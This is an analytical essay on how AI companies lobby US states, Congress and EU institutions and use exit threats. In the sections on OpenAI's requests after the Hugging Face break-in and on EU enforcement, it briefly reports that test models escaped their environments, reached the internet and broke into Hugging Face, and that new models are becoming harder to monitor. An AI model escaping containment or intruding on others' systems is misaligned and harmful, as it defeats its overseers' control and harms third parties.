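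OpenAI also wanted limits on what the states did. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), a post from July, lists three things state laws should contain: a published safety framework with risk assessments, incident reporting, and independent audits. Lehane warned against "policy creep" beyond these, and against states managing major national security risks or doing highly technical reviews, which Lehane would leave to federal experts. The list included audits because Illinois had just required them. One large state can therefore raise the common standard by going further, but OpenAI hoped to decide with the states where the standard would stop rising.

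Reverse federalism is an unusual kind of venue shopping because it leaves the decision with the states and tries to coordinate them. It also depends on legislators OpenAI may find harder to reach. Politico points out that the company cannot shape the laws of the whole country without Republicans. Axios reported that in September OpenAI hired Caulder Harvill-Childs, a Republican who had managed public policy for Meta, to cover the Southeast, and Jessica Schumer, a former Obama administration official whose father leads the Senate Democrats, to cover the Northeast (Curi, 2026, *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*).

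### The House draft of June 2026

On 3 June 2026 OpenAI published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI*, which asked for a federal framework built on the state laws and for a stronger federal testing centre. A day later Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft of the Great American AI Act. Like the 2025 moratorium, it offered companies a freeze on state laws, but this one would last three years and come with federal duties, including audits. According to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), the freeze covers state laws on the development of AI, so state laws on how businesses and schools use AI would probably survive.

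The length of the freeze affects who gains from it. Illinois's audits are due to begin in 2028. If Congress had passed the draft at the end of 2026, federal audits would have replaced them until late 2029, and states could then have legislated again unless Congress extended the freeze. Companies would have had reason to show by then that the federal rules worked, and campaigners would have had a date for reopening the question in the states. A ten-year moratorium with no federal rule gives companies and campaigners little reason to improve anything.

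In his July post, Lehane called the draft a productive step, said many of its provisions were worthy of support, and added that no draft with a realistic chance of passing would be perfect. He wrote of a "single national frontier safety regime" and did not use the word "preemption", although a single regime would require preemption unless every state chose to follow the federal rule.

### OpenAI's requests after the Hugging Face break-in

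In July 2026 models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this, but the company disclosed it voluntarily. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 August the company asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's, but OpenAI was the first major developer to ask for changes to the law.

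The request is some evidence of learning, because OpenAI asked a venue that already had authority over it for a stricter rule, and a company looking only for the weakest rule would not have asked. But the request was narrow. OpenAI proposed to cover conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and expose its confidential information, which closely describes what had just happened. Defining the gap in the law also gave OpenAI a chance to influence how California would fill it.

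OpenAI went further on 9 September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements based on models' capabilities, endorsed four California bills awaiting Newsom's signature, and supported audits in a frontier bill in Massachusetts. The California bills included SB 813, the scheme for independent verification organisations, and a bill requiring gene synthesis companies to screen their orders. Lehane wrote that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the four bills but had reconsidered because of the recent jump in models' capabilities. He also wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, without mentioning that the company opposed it in 2025.

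Lehane's tone changed between the July and September posts. After fearing policy creep in July, Lehane wrote in September that aligning state laws "does not mean freezing requirements in place". Lehane still wanted federal duties to apply only to a handful of large laboratories and not to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download.

Lehane's post asked Congress to act before it adjourned, while Republicans still controlled both chambers and polls pointed to Democratic gains. A company hoping for a moderate bill would want it from that Congress rather than the next, but a company worried about the risks would also want a law quickly, so the timing fits either motive. The odds of passage were poor. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported a week later that the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, wanted AI developers to regulate themselves, while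 the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted immediate action by Congress.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund the super PAC Leading the Future, which campaigns for a national framework that would override state rules. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, compares this with reverse federalism and argues that the two positions no longer contradict each other once OpenAI's call for federal rules is considered. Stan sees "who holds the pen" as the constant. This is plausible, but it treats Brockman's personal money as OpenAI's policy. Both strategies aim for a single national standard, but they differ on whether the states' stricter provisions would survive in it.

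### What the companies and their executives spend

The big technology companies still outspend the AI specialists on federal lobbying by a wide margin. In 2025 Meta spent $26.29 million, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Alphabet spent $13.1 million and Microsoft $9.36 million. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), from a campaign group on money in politics, gives figures for April to June 2026:

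| Company | Federal lobbying, April–June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | About $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |
| X, Musk's social network, which merged with xAI in 2025 | $190,000 |

These totals cover every subject the companies lobby on. Meta, for example, was also fighting over children's online safety, and Anthropic's filings list export controls and cybersecurity as well as AI safety standards.

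The specialists' lobbying spending is growing faster. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an October report by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million for July to September, 22% more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. The three had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. POGO's percentages work out to about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the same companies add up to $4.4 million, so the two groups must count differently and their totals can't be combined. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk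 antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter.

Far more money went into the 2026 elections, much of it from individuals. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted over $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and non-profits, but that total mixes company and personal gifts. The largest gifts that can be told apart are these:

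| Donor | Whose money | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, venture capitalists whose firm has invested in OpenAI | Personal | Leading the Future | $50 million |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Anna Brockman | Personal | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | Personal | Public First, a rival super PAC network | $1 million |
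| Anthropic | Company | Public First Action, a non-profit | $40 million |
| Meta | Company | Super PACs | $65 million, of which it got $25 million back |

The figures for Leading the Future come from a tracker run by the newsletter Citation Needed. It lists the gifts from Andreessen and Horowitz under their own names, while the news site NOTUS names their firm among the donors, so it is not always clear whether the money is personal or the company's. *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) reported Meta's refund in October.

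*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the non-profit Public First Action from spending its gifts on elections. But *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026), a New York Post story, reports that the non-profit gave $3 million to a PAC supporting a congressional candidate. Both can be true if the $3 million came from other donors, though a large gift for one purpose makes it easier to spend other donations elsewhere.

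Meta and Google also put money into state politics. By May 2026, super PACs they backed had spent $10.7 million on ten races for the California legislature, according to Politico. This gave them influence over who sits in the legislature, while OpenAI was mostly lobbying the governor.

The most expensive AI contest was in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for a seat in Congress. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported that Leading the Future's side paid for advertising that called such laws a "chaotic patchwork". Public First's side supported Bores. Sledge counted $21.3 million from the two networks on this race, out of $50.7 million they spent on primaries. Bores lost, after the industry's donors had spent heavily to keep him from taking his state's policy to Congress, which could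 copy or override it.

The general election went worse for the industry. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans the AI super PACs backed lost, including the South Carolina candidate on whom they spent the most. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that crypto and AI super PACs together spent $74.7 million on the losing side of the twelve competitive races called by the day after the election, and $28.3 million on the winning side. Given Sledge's 5%, most of that was probably crypto money, so White's figures are weak evidence about AI donors alone.

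### The cost of a patchwork

The companies want one national standard mainly because complying with many different ones is costly. Lehane argued in his July post that a patchwork of state laws is hard for regulators to enforce, confuses consumers, and takes developers' resources away from safety, especially at small companies. Bloomberg Government's opinion article *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* warns that companies could face 50 sets of safety standards and reporting agencies. It adds that California could in effect set AI policy for the whole country, which raises a concern about democracy as well as cost because people in other states can't vote there.

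The cost of a patchwork of state laws depends on how much the laws differ, and so far the frontier laws differ little. A developer that reports every serious incident within 72 hours, as New York and Illinois require, also meets California's 15-day deadline. Most of the costly duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so they do not reach the small companies Lehane mentions. State legislators have introduced hundreds of AI bills but passed only dozens, many of them on other subjects, such as chatbots for children. Lehane does not estimate the cost of the patchwork in either post.

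Critics also object to what the companies offered in place of state rules. The 2025 moratorium would have removed those rules without adding federal ones, and OpenAI's proposal that March would have replaced them with voluntary cooperation. This criticism applies less to the June draft, which paired the freeze with audits, and to OpenAI's September request for mandatory rules.

The companies' best argument is for a single federal tester. Few people can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, some of the necessary information is classified, and each additional outside body with deep access to a model is another place from which someone could steal it. These are good reasons, but they do not explain why a state should be unable to require an audit or an incident report while the federal government has no equivalent requirement.

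### Campaigners in the same venues

Safety campaigners move between the same institutions as the companies. Encode has worked on frontier bills in California, New York and Illinois, and Public First is active in federal elections. The sponsors of Illinois's law openly wanted to influence Washington. According to the law firm Akerman, Daniel Didech, who sponsored it in the Illinois House, said federal action would be preferable. Campaigners and OpenAI therefore both use state laws to work toward a national one. The campaigners hope each new state will add something, as Illinois did with audits. CSIS finds the same core provisions in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, so campaigners may have more chances to add to them.

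State officials also defended their own authority. The attorneys general who opposed the moratorium did not all want strict AI rules, but they shared an interest in keeping the power to make them. Preemption therefore draws opponents from both parties who would be much harder to recruit against an ordinary AI bill, which helps explain why a proposal backed by some of the richest companies in the world lost by 98 votes.

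Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money" is on the side of no regulation, but Anthropic's $40 million is a counterexample. Anthropic's critics object that regulation can hold back competitors, a point that James Andrew Lewis, a researcher and former diplomat, made to Earle. The objection is reasonable for expensive duties on small developers, but less so for existing state laws, which largely spare small developers.

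### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicts that the patchwork of state laws will continue but says a federal standard is possible. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that the administration prefers light rules and could veto any law. Londono sees this as an opportunity for a light federal law. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, so a strict bill would need many Republican votes to survive one.

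The election is a useful test of the prediction that companies change their preferred venue when politics change. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Behind the Curtain* that Meta has begun to strengthen its ties with Democrats. They also report that OpenAI planned a "more aggressive congressional drive" for mandatory safeguards, which Lehane calls "speed limits", starting in the weeks before the new Congress meets. A company that wanted only weak rules from Congress should have been losing interest by then, since Democrats already looked likely to win the House.

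This evidence is weaker than it looks because, while Trump is president and can veto bills, OpenAI can ask a Democratic Congress for strict rules without much risk of getting them. Its response to a particular bill will be more informative, especially if the bill lets states keep setting stricter rules, since OpenAI, Google and Meta asked for preemption in 2025. If such a bill comes close to passing with enough Republican votes to override a veto, OpenAI will have to choose between the mandatory national rules it has requested and the single standard it has wanted for longer.

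## Influencing the EU AI Act before and after it passed

Companies first lobbied over the text of the EU's AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021 and which came into force in August 2024. Since then they have lobbied over the Code of Practice, the technical standards, the dates on which duties begin and the Commission's use of its powers. Different officials are in charge at each stage, so a company that lost an argument over the text could make it again later.

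### OpenAI's 2022 paper

The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. A provider of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, must assess it, document it and make sure people can oversee it. The Commission's original proposal barely mentioned general-purpose models. By 2022 the Council and the Parliament were discussing whether to treat them as high-risk too, because customers could use them for high-risk purposes.

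Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022 and told them they were worried that the Act would classify general-purpose AI systems as high-risk. In September, OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page paper, which was not public until Perrigo (2023) obtained it through freedom of information requests and reported on it in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. OpenAI wrote of its language model, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," but accepted that customers could use it in high-risk ways.

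In the paper, OpenAI mainly asked for a change to a draft from the Council. The draft exempted a provider from the high-risk duties if its instructions ruled out high-risk uses, unless it had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI objected that this would reward companies for not looking for misuse. It proposed exempting any provider that ruled out high-risk uses, "performs periodic assessments to understand the possibility of misuse" and "implements reasonable mitigation measures to address those risks". The objection was good, but under OpenAI's wording the provider would have been the first to judge whether its own measures were reasonable. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that the paper amounted to "trust us to self-regulate".

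OpenAI did well on most of its requests:

| OpenAI's request in 2022 | The final Act |
|---|---|
| Exempt general-purpose systems from the high-risk class on the three conditions above | General-purpose models have their own chapter. A customer that turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk use takes on the high-risk duties. |
| Drop a proposal in the Parliament to class systems as high-risk if their text could pass for a person's, and rely on labelling | The proposal is gone, and providers must mark AI-generated content. |
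| Limit the high-risk categories in hiring and education to uses with "a material impact on a person's employment or educational opportunities" | Systems that do not materially influence a decision are exempt, unless they profile people. |
| Let providers make safety updates without a new assessment | There is no general exemption, but changes the provider planned for in the first assessment do not trigger a new one. |

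The Act also imposes extra duties, not under discussion in 2022, on models trained with more than 10^25 operations. OpenAI therefore avoided one set of duties and later became subject to another. Its spokesperson told Perrigo that the company had supported a separate category for such models.

It is harder to say how much of this was OpenAI's doing. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, told Perrigo that "they got what they asked for", but Microsoft and Google had asked for much the same, and the US government made a similar argument a month after OpenAI did. In April 2023, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), the Parliament's negotiators deleted the entry that would have made general-purpose AI high-risk as such, but OpenAI had sent its paper to the Commission and the Council. It may also have lobbied the Parliament, which Perrigo's documents would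 not show because they came from the Commission. OpenAI said it had written the paper at the request of EU policymakers.

The paper is also in tension with Sam Altman's request to the US Senate in May 2023 for licensing of the most capable models. The two positions do not strictly conflict, because Altman was describing a rule for future models more powerful than GPT-3. But by then OpenAI had spent a year in Brussels arguing for lighter duties, and few people outside the EU institutions knew about it.

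### The fight over foundation models in 2023

ChatGPT came out two months after OpenAI sent its paper, and general-purpose models became the most contested part of the Act. In June 2023 the Parliament voted for binding duties on the providers of all "foundation models", its term for roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose models. The Parliament, the Council and the Commission then had to agree on a single text. By mid-November Spain, then chairing the Council, was proposing basic transparency duties for every model and heavier ones for models in very wide use, as Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* explains.

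At a meeting of a technical committee of the Council on 9 November, representatives of France, Germany and Italy opposed any rules on foundation models, and the Parliament's side reportedly walked out two hours early, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). The three governments then circulated a paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, as Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported. Developers would face no penalties at first. They would publish technical data sheets about each model, including its intended uses and the results of bias studies, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*.

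European companies had a large part in this. France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha argued against regulating foundation models, as TIME reported that November. Aleph Alpha had money from SAP and Bosch and enthusiastic support from the German government, while Cédric O, a co-founder of Mistral and former French digital minister, led Mistral's lobbying, according to Fortune (2023). Neither company needed to win over the Commission or the Parliament, since a few large member states can block a law in the Council. Marshall and Bernhagen consider this form of venue shopping typical of the EU.

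Taylor Wessing attributes the governments' change of position to pressure from these companies. That is probably part of the explanation, but the governments also had their own reasons to want European competitors to OpenAI, and they might have sided with Mistral without much persuading. According to The Decoder, the three governments objected to an earlier idea of binding only the largest providers, most of them American, because customers might then trust smaller European providers less. The position they settled on would have freed OpenAI and Google from binding duties too, which counts against reading their paper as simple favouritism.

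The institutions reached a deal in December 2023. It kept binding duties and two tiers, but set the upper tier by capability, with training compute as the main test. Developers of open-source models below that tier were exempt from most of the documentation duties, which suited Mistral. Fines for general-purpose models started a year after the duties. The three governments had also sought an initial period without penalties, but the final version was much shorter and firmer. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which took a small stake in the company. Some members of the Parliament were angry because they had just made concessions in the name of European independence.

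### The Code of Practice and who signed it

The debate then moved to the Code of Practice. Euronews reported in May 2025 that thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with about 1,000 participants. Companies now had to persuade experts rather than legislators, and the arguments were far more technical.

Campaigners said access was unequal. An April report covered by Euronews (2025) found that civil society groups, publishers and small companies mostly took part in workshops by upvoting questions with emojis on an online platform. Former negotiators of the Act objected that the March draft made it optional to assess some risks, including risks to elections, that they believed the law already covered. Brando Benifei, who had led the negotiations for the Parliament, told Fortune (2025) that there was pressure from the United States and that giving in to it "would never be enough". After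 meeting the AI Office, he expected the drafters to consider the objections.

The Code was due on 2 May and came out on 10 July. A Commission official told Euronews that participants had asked for more time to comment. The final version has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of the most capable models.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that companies that signed the Code of Practice could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they also get a seat on the Signatory Taskforce, where the AI Office chairs discussions of how to apply the Code. The Commission lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, but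 none of the large Chinese developers.

The companies gave quite different reasons:

- Anthropic said the Code advanced transparency, safety and accountability, which it had long supported.
- OpenAI presented its signature as a commitment to giving Europeans capable and secure models.
- Google signed while warning that the Act and the Code could slow AI in Europe, and that parts of the Code departed from EU copyright law or could expose trade secrets. Its global affairs president, Kent Walker, had called the draft a "step in the wrong direction" that February, as GZERO Media's *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe* reported.
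- xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said it supported AI safety but considered the copyright provisions an overreach and other parts harmful to innovation.
- Meta refused to sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and went far beyond the Act, according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025).

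Kaplan said in February that Meta would not sign, five months before there was a final text, so Meta's refusal cannot have depended much on the details of the text. xAI's position matches its conduct in the United States, where it sued California over the state's training-data law. In both places it accepted or ignored the safety rules and fought the rules about data.

Signing the Code of Practice did not necessarily mean endorsing the AI Act. In July 2025, 46 leaders of large European companies asked for a two-year pause in the Act, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Rejects European Commission’s AI Code of Practice, Citing ‘Overreach’*. Mistral's chief executive was among them, though Mistral signed the Code that month. Kaplan cited the same letter to defend Meta's refusal to sign. Support from European companies was useful to an American company accused of putting its own interests before Europe's.

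### The Digital Omnibus

The campaign for a pause partly succeeded. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Legislators split off the AI amendments and hurried them through before the high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Parliament and the Council adopted them in June, and they entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

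The amending law postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and policing, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed the duties for AI built into products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It also narrowed the definition of a safety component and simplified paperwork for smaller companies. But it also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

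The Digital Omnibus on AI did not change the duties on general-purpose models, the date the Commission could start enforcing them or the threshold of 10^25 operations. The main change for frontier developers was that the AI Office became the sole supervisor of most systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own model, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains.

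The trade associations and companies had asked for much more than this. CCIA Europe's *Position Paper on the European Commission’s Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the European arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, lists its requests in detail. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back of digital rights* (2026) quotes others from submissions to the Commission. Some of them can be followed from the lobbying papers to the final law:

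| Request | Who asked | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the whole Act | Meta | No | No |
| Delay the high-risk duties | CCIA Europe, DigitalEurope | Yes | Yes |
| Fix the new dates, so that the Commission cannot bring them forward | CCIA Europe | No | Yes |
| A 12-month grace period for marking AI-generated content | CCIA Europe | Six months, for existing systems | Four months, for existing systems |
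| End the public registration of systems that a company has judged not to be high-risk | DigitalEurope, Dot Europe | Yes | No |
| Raise the compute threshold for the most capable models | CCIA Europe | No | No |
| Give small companies' relief to companies of every size | CCIA Europe | No | No |

The industry did better with the Commission than with the legislators, who kept the registration duty and shortened the grace period. CCIA Europe's *AI Omnibus*, a statement issued when negotiators reached the deal in May 2026, called the delay "the bare minimum". Banks, employers and manufacturers, which use AI for high-risk purposes, probably gained more than the companies that train the models.

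There was also a good reason for the delay unrelated to Big Tech. Companies were supposed to show compliance with technical standards that the standards bodies had not finished. DigitalEurope's *AI omnibus* (2026) adds that official guidance was late and that several member states were still setting up their enforcement authorities. Enforcing the law under these conditions would have been especially hard on small companies.

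DigitalEurope and CCIA Europe both originally wanted the law's duties delayed until at least 12 months after standards or similar guidance came out. Since companies' engineers sit on the committees that write the standards, this would have given the industry some control over when the duties began. By January 2026 CCIA Europe was asking for fixed dates. Fixed dates protect companies from a sudden early start, but they also mean that slow committee work cannot postpone the duties further without another law.

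The result disappointed critics on both sides. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the EU had only given itself more time. In *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, Stan (2026) reports that businesses found the wider simplification drive slow and complicated, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far.

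The Commission also proposed changes to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, that would make it easier to train models on Europeans' personal data. Google, Meta and OpenAI would all benefit, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU to delay high risk AI rules until 2027* (2025). In the summer of 2026 the Parliament and the Council were still negotiating these changes, which may benefit frontier developers more than the finished parts of the package.

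### Studies of the lobbying

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two campaign groups that monitor lobbying, did the most detailed study of the Omnibus. They compared the Commission's proposals with papers that companies and associations had submitted, looking for similar wording or aims. Seven of the eight changes they examined were a close match for industry positions, according to The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026).

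This method shows clearly which companies wanted what, since it relies on their own words, but it cannot show that the Commission acted because they asked. Governments wanted some of the same changes, and the German government had lobbied for one of them. The researchers concluded that insurers' lobbying had been decisive for another. The groups also started from changes that the Commission did propose. A study that started from the industry's requests would have found more failed requests, such as Meta's to pause the whole Act. Because the study came out in January 2026, it compares lobbying papers with the proposal, which the legislators later changed.

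The groups also estimate that the digital industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025. These estimates cover lobbying on all digital laws and depend on what companies declare. The groups count 38 meetings between Meta and far-right members of the Parliament since the 2024 election, compared with one in the previous five years. However, far-right parties gained seats in that election, and the rule requiring all members to publish their meetings with lobbyists dates only from late 2023, so some earlier meetings may have gone unrecorded.

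The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, has compared developers' lobbying records company by company, mostly from press reports. It records that Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI lobbied against strict duties on general-purpose models in 2022 and 2023, and found no public information on Anthropic or xAI. A lack of public information may mean that a company did not lobby or that no journalist looked into it. For xAI there is a simpler explanation, since Musk founded the company only in 2023.

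### The route through Washington

American companies can also ask their own government to put pressure on the EU. The US government has no vote on the AI Act, so it is not strictly a venue, but it can influence those that are, especially through trade. These companies already have a powerful government at home that is willing to take their side, whereas the betting companies that went to Antigua had to find a foreign one.

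American officials criticised the Act before Donald Trump returned to office. Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) quotes a paper the Biden administration sent the EU in October 2022, which said that risk-management duties for all general-purpose providers would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible". The pressure became much more public in 2025. Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI rules at a summit in Paris in February. In April the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments to oppose the draft Code, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook* (2025). Bertuzzi reported that when companies signed the Code that summer, the administration accused the Commission of forcing them to. In November, five days after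 the Commission proposed the Omnibus, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules.

Some of the companies' requests for this kind of help are public. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, Google asked the government to oppose foreign transparency rules that would make developers reveal trade secrets, and criticised disclosure requirements the EU was considering. In a passage about copyright in its own submission that month, OpenAI asked the government to stop other countries from imposing their legal regimes on American AI companies. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on a podcast in January 2025 that the US government should defend its technology companies against the EU, although he was talking mainly about fines and content rules.

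These requests may have led to the April 2025 letter or Lutnick's offer, though this is only an inference. The letter came a month after the submissions and made similar complaints, but the administration disliked EU digital rules regardless of Google's requests. The companies' requests also differed from the administration's position. Google objected to disclosure and OpenAI to copyright law, while the administration opposed the whole Code, including the safety chapter that both companies later signed.

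The effect on the EU is also uncertain. The Commission published all three chapters of the Code despite the letter, and the Omnibus did not change the rules on general-purpose models that Washington had attacked most directly. Lutnick's remark came after the Commission's proposal and so cannot explain it. American pressure may have made the Commission more willing to propose delays elsewhere, but European industry was asking for those too. The companies added to the pressure by warning that they might withhold products from Europe.

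### Enforcement and standards

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the EU market, and impose fines. It gained these powers within weeks of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face and of the similar escapes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed.

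By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their safety and security practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which summarises a report by the news site Rapporteur. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, but the Commission's spokesperson confirmed the questions.

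Much of the evidence in such a case comes from the company under investigation. In an open letter that Uuk also describes, campaign groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check those declarations, such as those on training compute and test results, and to use the full range of powers if the answers were unsatisfactory. If the AI Office cannot check what a company tells it, the company can gain more from how it describes an incident than from another amendment.

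The companies want more of the rules to come from the industry. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued in September 2026 that industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, could keep up with cybersecurity risks and avoid a "race to the bottom". Their case is reasonable, because safety methods change faster than legislation and few people outside the developers know how to secure a frontier model. Their proposal also differs from the one France, Germany and Italy made in 2023, because binding duties and fines now back any standard.

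But industry standards could have more legal force in the EU than the phrase suggests. Under the Act, developers can use the Code to show compliance only until there is a harmonised standard, which a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Developers that follow the standard are then presumed to comply, as with high-risk systems. If developers' engineers wrote most of the standard, they could replace Code requirements that their employers had failed to remove during drafting, such as outside evaluation. The Commission would still have to accept the standard first.

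The compute threshold could be reopened in a similar way. The associations did not get it raised in the Omnibus, but under the amended Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission must adjust it when technology makes that necessary. It does this through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that it writes itself. The Parliament or the Council can veto a delegated act but cannot amend it. A company that wants its next model to fall below the threshold now has to persuade the Commission's staff to change it, and the change takes effect only if neither the Parliament nor the Council objects.

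## Fear of losing models and investment in the United Kingdom and Europe

Reopening a rule in another institution takes time and may fail. A company can instead make an exit threat, warning that it will withhold products or investment if the government adopts the rule. It may not need to state the threat, because a government that fears losing a product may hold back from regulating on its own.

### How exit threats work

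A company gains by leaving a market only if complying would cost more than the profit it makes there. A developer that makes a profit of 50 units in a country and would spend 5 on compliance should stay, even if it has threatened to leave. But ministers cannot see those numbers, and the company has a reason to exaggerate the cost.

Suppose ministers think a safety law would bring 10 units of benefit and that losing the newest models would do 200 units of harm. They should pass the law only if they think it adds less than a 5% chance of losing the models. They would pass it if they put that chance at 2%, but not at 10%. When the possible loss is this large, a company can stop a law by slightly raising ministers' estimate of the risk, and a vague remark may be enough.

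News of a product delayed in another country can have the same effect without any remark. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that governments in market economies look after business without being asked, because officials suffer when investment and jobs fall. Political scientists call this structural power. It is hard to study because it produces no letters or meetings, and a minister who drops a bill out of fear looks much like one who has decided the bill is bad. The best evidence is usually the reasons ministers give.

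A developer can serve British customers from a data centre in Norway, so a threat to invest elsewhere would cost it less to carry out than a threat to stop selling in Britain. Investing elsewhere would punish the government, but it would not free the company from a law on models sold in Britain.

### Altman's remark about leaving the EU

In May 2023, three weeks before the European Parliament voted for binding duties on foundation models, Sam Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. Altman was worried that the draft would class ChatGPT and GPT-4 as high-risk. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible for the internal market, accused the company of attempting blackmail. Two days after his London remark, Altman wrote on Twitter that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

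Altman's remark worked as a threat, whatever he intended, because legislators were still writing the text and OpenAI had been lobbying against the high-risk classification for a year. Its literal meaning was only that OpenAI, like any company, would have to stop selling what it could not lawfully sell.

The threat to withdraw was more believable because OpenAI had just left one European market. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. OpenAI restored access about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data. The withdrawal was a compliance choice, and it showed that OpenAI would leave a market in response to an order and make modest changes to return.

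The remark had little visible effect. The Parliament adopted its duties anyway. The final Act did not apply the high-risk label to general-purpose models, but others besides OpenAI had also opposed that label. OpenAI stayed in Europe and signed the Code of Practice in 2025.

### Products withheld from Europe

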